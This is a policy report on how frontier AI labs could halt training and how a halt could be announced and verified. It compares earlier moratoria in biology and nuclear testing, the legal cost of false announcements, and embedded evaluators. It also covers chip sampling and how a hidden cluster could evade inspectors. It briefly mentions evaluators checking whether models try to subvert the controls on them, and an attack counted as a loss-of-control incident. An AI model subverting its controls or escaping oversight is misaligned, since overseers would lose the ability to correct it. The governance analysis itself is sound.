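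## Earlier moratoria in biology and nuclear testing

Rivals have stopped risky work together before. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and again in 2012, and the US government suspended funding for a class of virus research in 2014. Even earlier, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went almost three years without testing a nuclear weapon. All four moratoria lasted well over 90 days. But those who stopped were mostly university scientists and governments, which, unlike AI labs, don't lose customers during a pause.

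### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. They copied the combined, or recombinant, DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect laboratory workers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg had already paused some of his own research when the president of the National Academy of Sciences asked him for advice.

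On 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They urged caution about adding other animal DNA to bacteria, but didn't ask anyone to stop doing it. Researchers could resume the postponed experiments once someone had evaluated the hazards or found a good way to contain them, and an international meeting early the next year would discuss both.

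The Berg letter was more specific than any of the AI statements of 2026. Berg and his colleagues named the work to stop, stopped it at once and gave a condition for resuming. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the first gene-cloning experiments, so the group had research of its own to give up.

Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to confirm this, and Berg had organised the moratorium, so he isn't a neutral witness. His claim is still plausible because few laboratories had the technique, and a biologist who broke the moratorium would have struggled to publish the results.

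The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to Time's *Doomsday*, 134 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and reporters. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed most of the work should proceed, with containment to match the estimated risk. For low-risk experiments, scientists had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. High-risk experiments required air locks, showers and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

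The moratorium lasted seven months for most of the work, but Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates its end to 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines. Within a few years scientists had concluded that the dangers were minimal. When a reporter asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but according to Distillations he wasn't sure he would do it again.

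### H5N1 influenza, 2012 to 2013

The next moratorium began after two teams altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. In December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that might let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) describes.

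On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed not to do research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or to experiment with the live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. Other flu research continued. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they said that governments and organisations needed time to discuss the work.

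The pause was due to end in March, but the researchers extended it while governments reviewed the safety conditions. By October, three of them, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions should restart. Governments had by then reached different conclusions about containment. Dutch advisers still thought an enhanced version of the second-highest level of laboratory containment was enough, while Canada's health agency required the highest.

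The researchers declared the moratorium over in January 2013, about a year after it began. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The United States was one of the slower countries, and its new framework for funding such experiments was dated 21 February 2013, according to the NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by federal biosecurity advisers.

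No outsider formally checked that the signatories had stopped. But the signatories included the leaders of both teams that had made the viruses, and anyone else would have needed a specialised laboratory and usually a permit to do the work.

### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Virologists do some of this research to learn which mutations would make a virus more dangerous. In 2014 government laboratories had accidents involving anthrax and bird flu. These made officials doubt that even good laboratories were safe enough for gain-of-function experiments, though the accidents hadn't involved any.

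On 17 October, the U.S. government (2014) stopped releasing new funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also encouraged other scientists to pause voluntarily. The moratorium was only partly compulsory. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. government (2014) explained that work under federal contracts had stopped, but that ongoing work under grants was "subject to a voluntary pause".

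The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The final number was 21, and 10 of those later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH director Francis Collins said the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended, Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports.

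Officials had expected to spend six months getting advice and three writing a policy. The advisers took about 20 months and the government took another 18. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the framework's eight criteria, including that no equally effective but safer method exists.

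Funding agencies knew what they were paying for, so they could enforce the pause without inspectors, but they had difficulty deciding which experiments it covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research, describes an informal NIH committee that advised on this. The NIH decided that experiments with hybrid coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan fell outside the pause. Some of the hybrids later proved more harmful in mice with human genes, and critics have disputed the decision ever since. Officials had to predict an experiment's result before anyone had done it, and labs faced the same problem with the 2023 open letter on AI.

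The restrictions left a larger gap by not covering privately funded experiments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought they should, and in 2016 the biosecurity advisers recommended looking for ways to oversee the most dangerous research regardless of who funded it.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The nuclear moratorium is the only one of the four between declared enemies. The Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests when it announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, so it gave up little at first, like a lab that announces a halt between training runs. But the announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The US diplomat Alexander Akalovsky also recalled large demonstrations against testing, especially in England, in an interview with ADST (2016), an oral history project.

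In August President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend its tests from 31 October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a treaty in Geneva. Britain also stopped. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then and exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, which American instruments detected. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too.

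The American suspension was supposed to last a year. In 1959 Eisenhower extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which, according to Time, complained that it was holding back research on compact weapons. When the extension ran out, he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The moratorium lasted another 20 months without a treaty or an American promise not to test, continuing even after France's first nuclear test in February 1960.

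Each side could detect the other's large explosions in the atmosphere because they spread radioactive debris. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared that inspections would reveal how much it had exaggerated the size of its arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Neither side is known to have held a secret full-scale test during the moratorium. But in 1960 and 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran dozens of tiny nuclear experiments that American officials didn't count as tests. Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive.

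The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing and set off a bomb the next day. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes the decision to the deadlock over inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev instead blamed Western threats of war over Germany, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The Berlin Wall had gone up less than three weeks earlier, so his explanation may have been more than propaganda. President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", and the United States tested underground on 15 September.

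Two years later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left underground tests legal, so the ban covered only tests they could detect without inspectors.

### Why they lasted

The four moratoria compare as follows.

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Gain-of-function funding | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Molecular biologists worldwide | 39 flu researchers | 21 projects, 10 later exempted | United States, Britain, Soviet Union |
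| Who asked or ordered | 11 scientists | The researchers themselves | US government | Each government for itself |
| Planned length | Until an assessment of the hazards | 60 days | Under a year | One year, for the United States |
| Actual length | About seven months for most work | About a year | Three years and two months | About 34 months |
| Check on compliance | Colleagues and funders | Colleagues and national regulators | Funding agencies | Remote detection, no inspectors |
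| What ended it | Agreed containment rules | Safety rules in enough countries | A new federal review process | Soviet tests |

All three moratoria with a planned length lasted well beyond it. In biology, this happened because scientists or officials had tied the end to new rules, which came late. A halt to AI training announced for 60 days could likewise pass 90 if the labs promised to wait for an outside body to finish its work. However, the conditions the labs set in 2026 let them decide the timing themselves.

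The small number of people or governments involved helped each moratorium. Eleven biologists could speak for a field whose members all knew one another, and only three governments had nuclear weapons to test in 1958. The NIH also funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA research, so it could withhold money from laboratories that ignored its guidelines.

The ability to detect violations mattered most between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had no common funder and little trust in each other. It let Eisenhower continue the suspension without relying on Moscow's word about large tests. It didn't prevent the Soviet tests of 1961, but it let the United States respond quickly.

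The moratoria also covered less than a halt to frontier training would. Flu researchers could still study the virus in other ways, and most biologists in 1974 could continue experiments outside the two paused types. In this respect the biology moratoria look more like Anthropic's pause of its riskiest RL environments than like a halt. The nuclear moratorium stopped every test explosion, but factories kept building bombs from existing designs, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. A lab that stopped training but kept selling its finished models would be similar.

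### The case for the comparison

Some writers take Asilomar as evidence that AI developers could hold back too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the conference to show that scientists may voluntarily limit their research when facing new threats they aren't sure they can contain. That is true, but the biologists postponed a small part of their work and expected to do most of that part later, while the treaty would have AI companies give up the goal that some of them were founded to pursue.

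*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the Asilomar conference to answer the objection that regulation would stop progress. The biologists paused, agreed on containment rules, and then did decades of valuable research with no documented harm to public health. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* similarly concludes that oversight and innovation can be compatible.

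The good safety record may not show that containment rules would control a real danger. Berg wrote in 2004 that the overwhelming view by then was that the experiments had posed no risk. If so, they would have been safe without containment. The record does show that a field can stop for seven months, accept strict rules and still flourish.

### The case against it

Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 1975 the scientists had decided before a determined opposition could form. Later issues, he wrote, were often "beset with economic self-interest" as well as moral conflict. He also pointed out that most gene researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, and Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* contrasts them with AI scientists, most of whom work for companies. Josh Thorsteinson,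 commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks a voluntary moratorium would be much harder for AI.

Berg and his colleagues could commit their laboratories to stop by signing, because they ran them. Most of the AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter did not have that power over their companies.

Biology soon came under commercial pressure. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Yi (2025) shows that the prospect of cloning genes set off controversies over both public health and commercialisation. Stanford University applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing a rival group to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe.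 They destroyed the clones, but the public didn't learn of the breach for months. This episode is probably a better guide than the 1974 moratorium to how AI labs would behave under a halt, since a lab with a valuable model at stake would be similarly tempted to start early and have a similar chance of hiding it.

A halt by all five American frontier AI labs would be easier to coordinate than the H5N1 pause in one respect, because it would need fewer decisions than the pause had signatories. But the labs have no common funder, and cloud providers, the closest thing to one, could stop only two of them. The labs also face an antitrust risk that university biologists did not.

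The nuclear case fits the labs' rivalry better, but training is much less visible than an atmospheric explosion. RAND, which compared AI with four other technologies, including nuclear technology and genetic engineering, stresses that physical and non-physical assets pose different problems for governance. AI involves both kinds. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, but a large training run needs buildings full of chips. Outsiders can see the buildings, but they can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers.

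A halt also has to seem fair to whoever is behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One lesson Boudreaux and colleagues draw is that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, which made it easier for them to stop testing. An AI halt that started everywhere on the same day would preserve the American lead, and China might prefer to catch up first.

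Kennedy's complaint about Soviet preparations also applies to AI. During a halt, a lab could collect data, write training code and install new chips, then start a larger run on the day the halt ended. Rivals that had used the time for safety work would then be behind. The labs could reduce this risk by agreeing to give notice before restarting, as Eisenhower promised to do, but this would only help if every lab agreed.

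## How a halt would be announced and checked

Nobody can detect a training run from afar the way American instruments detected large Soviet nuclear tests, so the first evidence of a halt would almost certainly be the lab's own announcement. How believable the announcement is depends partly on what the lab would lose by lying.

### The cost of a false announcement

A false announcement carries the least risk when it is made in a leader's essay. If the head of a private company wrote on a personal website that training had stopped when it hadn't, he would mainly risk his reputation. That risk can deter him, because many employees would know the truth and one of them might tell a journalist. But essays seldom contain claims precise enough to be false. Amodei's promise to stop if AI couldn't be built safely, for example, is about a future decision, and it would be hard to sue him over it.

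A false company post is riskier, since the FTC and state attorneys general can sue over claims that mislead customers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. His quoted complaint concerned OpenAI's control of its models and its internal culture, so the suit may not show how a court would treat a false claim of a pause. A post can also be true but late, as when OpenAI disclosed its October restart three weeks afterwards.

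State law adds a modest penalty for false reports. California's SB 53 forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about whether it is following its safety framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.29 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. No state law specifically requires a lab to report a halt, so many halts would never be reported under these laws.

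The heaviest penalties are for false statements to investors.

| Form of announcement | Who could act if it was false | What the company would risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's essay | Staff, customers and officials; investors if they traded on it | Mostly reputation, unless investors sue | Few precise claims |
| Company post | The same, plus the FTC and state attorneys general | Court orders and consumer-law penalties | The company chooses when to publish |
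| Report under state law | State attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation in California | No specific duty to report a halt |
| Securities filing | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors and shareholders | Large damages; prison for executives who knowingly certify a false report | Needs to include only what matters to investors |

### What Anthropic's listing changes

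A company going public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Investors who bought shares under it can sue over a material falsehood without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic hoped to sell roughly $100 billion in shares, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. If it had invented the pretraining delay disclosed in its prospectus, everyone who bought in the offering could sue, though a court would award damages only for losses connected to the falsehood.

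The listing also made it legally riskier to lie outside official filings. US law prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling shares, whether the false statement appears in a filing, an essay or a social media post. In 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. Amodei's September essay came out before the public could buy Anthropic's shares, but his November essay came out 11 days after trading began, so a false account of the January start date could have misled people trading the shares that day.

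A listed company's statements about its plans have more legal protection than its statements about the present. "We intend to start no large run before April" is a forward-looking statement, and the law protects many of these if the company adds meaningful warnings, though not in an initial public offering. "We have run no pretraining since 1 January" is a claim of fact, and an executive who knew it was false would have a much weaker defence. A lab that wanted investors to believe in its halt should therefore repeat factual claims like this one while the halt lasts.

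A listed company might not have to announce a halt at once. American companies must report certain events within four business days, including material cybersecurity incidents, but stopping a training run isn't on the list. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, tells companies to disclose material news promptly, with some exceptions. Apart from that rule, the company could wait for its next regular report. On the usual schedule for a newly listed company, Anthropic's annual report for 2026 is due by 31 March 2027, so a halt that began on 1 January could reach its 90th day before the report appeared.

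A lab such as Anthropic that had halted training but not yet announced it could face a shareholder lawsuit if it told investors only that it "may pause training." In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over a similar warning. Alphabet had described security problems only as a possibility when it allegedly already knew of one. It later settled for $350 million.

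Google and Meta have been subject to these rules for years. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, became subject to them earlier in 2026 when it listed its shares, but OpenAI was still private when Anthropic filed. Investors can also sue a private company for fraud, but it has fewer shareholders who could sue and files no quarterly reports that could contain false statements.

Shareholders can punish a false announcement more easily than they can end a real halt. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company whose members are Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust can elect most of the board. Outside investors who disliked a halt could sell their shares or sue, but they couldn't vote the directors out.

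### When a halt matters to investors

Disclosure rules depend on whether a fact is "material", which means a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether a possible event is material, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. If Anthropic's directors thought there was a one in five chance of a halt that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and the possibility might be material even before they decided whether to halt.

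The rent Anthropic would owe during a halt would be enough to get investors' attention. International Business Times Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* reports that one equipment lease carries about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or more than $6 billion every 90 days on average. Anthropic could afford that for a while, since it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint.

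Losing customers could hurt more, because most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and revenue could drop quickly if a rival released a better model during the halt. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue, or 5% each on average. Losing one customer of that size would reach the 5% change in a financial figure that the SEC's staff accept as a rough first test of materiality. The staff warn companies not to rely on that test alone.

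A stop to all frontier training for more than 90 days would therefore almost certainly be material for Anthropic. It would be less clearly material for Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising, and so would a two-week stop at either company. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a pretraining delay of just over a month, but that is weak evidence that its lawyers thought the delay was material. The prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, and lawyers tend to include anything an investor might later complain about.

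### What a checkable announcement contains

An announcement can be legally binding and still too vague for anyone to test. A useful one would contain five things.

- **The runs it covers.** The lab should include both pretraining and RL, at every site it owns or rents, with a limit in FLOP. It should also cap the total, since many runs just under the limit could add up to a large one.
- **A start date.** Outsiders need the day on which the last covered run stopped, and whether the lab interrupted it or it had finished anyway.
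- **The exceptions.** These might include small experiments, safety research and repairs to a model already on sale.
- **The condition for resuming.** This can be a date, a test result or an official's approval, as long as someone outside the lab could tell whether it had been met.
- **A named verifier.** The lab should say who will check, what they may see and when they will publish.

A lab could announce a halt in a short paragraph. For example, it could say that from 1 January to at least 10 April 2027 it will do no pretraining, and no RL run above 10^24 FLOP, at any site. It would continue small safety experiments, resume only after an outside assessor has published a review of its new safeguards, and let the same assessor read its computing records throughout. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025,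 so it would allow experiments but not the training of a frontier model.

Anthropic's notice of its pretraining delay covered the run, the timing and the exceptions, but it named no verifier and gave no condition for resuming that an outsider could test.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the most practical verifiers for a halt in the near future, because a few are already at work. Amodei wants them to check safety commitments, which would include a publicly announced halt.

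Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture are off limits.

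Even with these exclusions, METR would have most of what it would need to confirm a halt. It could see that no large job had run since a given date without knowing a model's architecture. It would need to compare the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, with the bills from each cloud provider. It could also look for new checkpoints and privately ask engineers what they had been working on.

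Publishing the result might be harder. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Anthropic counts computing and training information as commercially sensitive, and a check on a halt would produce that kind of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so Anthropic couldn't quietly remove an awkward finding.

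METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress shows how a halt might be checked. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data on training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says its heavy redactions protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

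Some useful facts were still published. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the assessment, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. Anthropic was therefore finishing training runs in the same months that it kept some of its RL environments closed. METR also said that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If Anthropic will let METR publish the months when runs ended and a general conclusion about compute, it could presumably let METR report that no large run had taken place since 1 January.

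METR is also willing to contradict the company it is reviewing. After comparing the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August, METR thought the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

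Anthropic could name a different verifier, and its choice would matter because evaluators differ in their access and independence. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture has a commercial conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the labs they assess. METR accepts no payment for its work, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

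No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

### Narrower access at OpenAI

Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

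OpenAI didn't design any of these projects to confirm a halt. METR can sample checkpoints from the large RL run, so it might notice if that run stopped producing them, but it would learn little about pretraining or other RL. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project that lasts only six weeks, less than half of a 90-day halt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one that lasts four months, which would be long enough if the dates matched.

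The main complaint is that the evaluators have much less access than employees. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four groups good picks but notes that they can't use Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and can talk only to certain staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, calls METR's scope "extremely narrow", and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

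Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and they think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. He asked his colleagues why those negotiations were happening, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

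Under one of those terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo during a halt that a large run had continued in secret, OpenAI could decline to attest. Unless Apollo could establish the claim independently, it could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the findings. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that someone had reported a secret run.

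OpenAI defends the terms, saying it worked them out with the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard for embedded assessments. It also describes the projects as a first phase. thezvi agrees that they are better than nothing and hopes they lead to something closer to the original promise. A lab about to announce a halt could easily write a better agreement just for checking the halt, because the evaluator would need access to many computing records but few research secrets.

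### Bills, power and satellite images

Evaluators depend heavily on what the lab shows them. Other evidence comes from outside the lab, although none of it is as specific.

If a lab gave back 100,000 rented chips during a halt, its cloud provider could confirm the return from the lab's bills. But a lab would probably keep its chips, either to serve customers or because its contract required it to pay anyway, and then the bills might not change. One provider's bills also would not show any training at another provider or on the lab's own chips.

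Power records can show whether a data centre is busy. A chip common in 2024 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. The utility would see a large drop in demand if the chips went idle, but might see only a small one if the lab moved them to inference.

Large training runs draw power in a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so a site's demand can swing sharply every few seconds. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warned that these swings could damage grid equipment and proposed smoothing them with software, chip settings and stored energy. Operators have good reason to adopt these methods, and as they do, this pattern, the clearest sign of training in a site's power use, will fade.

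Satellite images are best at showing how much computing a site could hold. Researchers at Epoch AI combine them with building permits to follow the construction of large data centres, whose cooling equipment and substations are hard to hide. Thermal images can show that a site is giving off heat, but neither kind of image can show what the chips are calculating. Satellites would therefore be more useful for finding a large site that a lab had not declared than for confirming that a known site had stopped training.

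### Why training looks like inference

An inspector inside the building could have trouble telling training, which changes a model's weights, from inference, which doesn't. Pretraining is fairly distinctive because thousands of chips have to exchange huge amounts of data with one another. RL is much harder to recognise because most of the chips' time can go to inference.

In RL, the model has to write its attempts before the lab can train it on them. For a model with *N* parameters, writing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes roughly 2*N* FLOP and learning from it takes about 6*N*, so writing accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic.

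Chips are much less efficient at writing, however, because they produce tokens one after another and spend much of their time moving data. Suppose they reach 10% of peak speed when writing and 40% when learning. The time per token is then proportional to 2*N*/0.1 = 20*N* for writing and 6*N*/0.4 = 15*N* for learning, so writing takes about 57% of the chips' time. If the lab discards half the attempts, that share rises to about 73%.

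An inspector who picked a chip at random in such a run would therefore usually find it doing inference. The model would be writing code, as it might for a customer, but the code would go to a scoring program. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to trace where the code went or check whether the model's weights were changing.

Tracing the model's answers requires looking at customers' requests, which Anthropic has put off limits even to METR. Comparing token totals might be enough. If the lab's billing system recorded 50 trillion tokens sold in a month and its chips had generated 80 trillion, the lab would have to account for the other 30 trillion. Its own researchers' coding agents might explain many of them.

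Checking the weights is less intrusive. At the start of a halt, an inspector could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compute it again at random times. Matching codes would show that nobody had replaced the copy in service with a newly trained one, though a lab could still be training another copy elsewhere.

*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) tested a way of checking which model had produced an answer. A verifier runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and compares its output with what the provider reported. Using 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly detect a model that a provider had compressed to 4-bit numbers. Inspectors could use something similar to confirm that chips were serving the declared model. If the declared work accounted for nearly all of a chip's time, little would be left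 for training.

### Reports from the chips, and inspections

Inspectors would need less access to a lab's records if the chips reported their own use. Petrie and colleagues proposed a design for this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitored the chip. This processor could confirm that the chip had followed an agreed rule, or stop it from breaking one, without revealing the lab's code or data.

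The design would take time to deploy because it needs new hardware, and the labs already have enormous numbers of ordinary chips. Officials may get a simpler tool sooner. According to thezvi, Amodei supports a chip security bill, and the version introduced in Congress in 2025 would require exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. That would help find smuggled chips, but a chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is training a model.

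In their 2025 review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND concluded that governments could eventually rely on six largely independent methods to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three, such as whistleblower programmes, depend on people. Combining methods helps because a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices, so a halt that began in early 2027 would have to rely mainly on people and existing records.

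Inspectors could do a good deal without special chips. They could count the machines at each declared site, compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records, and look at what a random sample was running. If a fraction *f* of the chips were secretly training, and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1% of a lab's chips were being used for training, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time, however many chips the lab had. This assumes that inspectors can recognise training, which is optimistic for RL, and that the lab can't clear the machines before they arrive. Inspectors would need to come without warning and more than once.

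Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical during the halt. Serving a model usually requires fast connections within a group of chips but not between groups, while pretraining needs them across thousands of chips. Inspectors could have the lab disconnect the fast cables between groups, then seal them and check the seals later, while customers continued to use the models. This would obstruct pretraining more than RL, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks can work separately and need only occasional updates to the weights. The method will probably become less effective as researchers find ways to train over slower connections.

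### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

A sample can't include chips that inspectors don't know about. How much this matters depends on what a lab could train on them. Suppose it has 10,000 undeclared chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. The hidden cluster could therefore complete a run 1.5 times as large as GPT-4's, but only about 6% as large as Grok 4's.

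| Size of run | Total FLOP | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the example announcement | 10^24 | about 320 | 0.03% |
| GPT-4, estimated | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 6,800 | 0.7% |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | about 32,000 | 3.2% |
| Grok 4, estimated | 5 × 10^26 | about 161,000 | 16% |

If the lab had a million chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 would still be enough for a run larger than GPT-4's. Inspectors would have to account for about 99.3% to rule out a run the size of GPT-4's, but just over 84% to rule out one the size of Grok 4's. It therefore looks feasible to prove that a lab hasn't pretrained a new model at the frontier's usual scale, though close to impossible to prove that it has trained nothing.

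The table makes the inspectors' job look somewhat easier than it is. Newer chips are several times faster, so a lab would need to hide fewer of them. The same 10,000 chips would also do twice as much computation in a 180-day halt as in a 90-day one.

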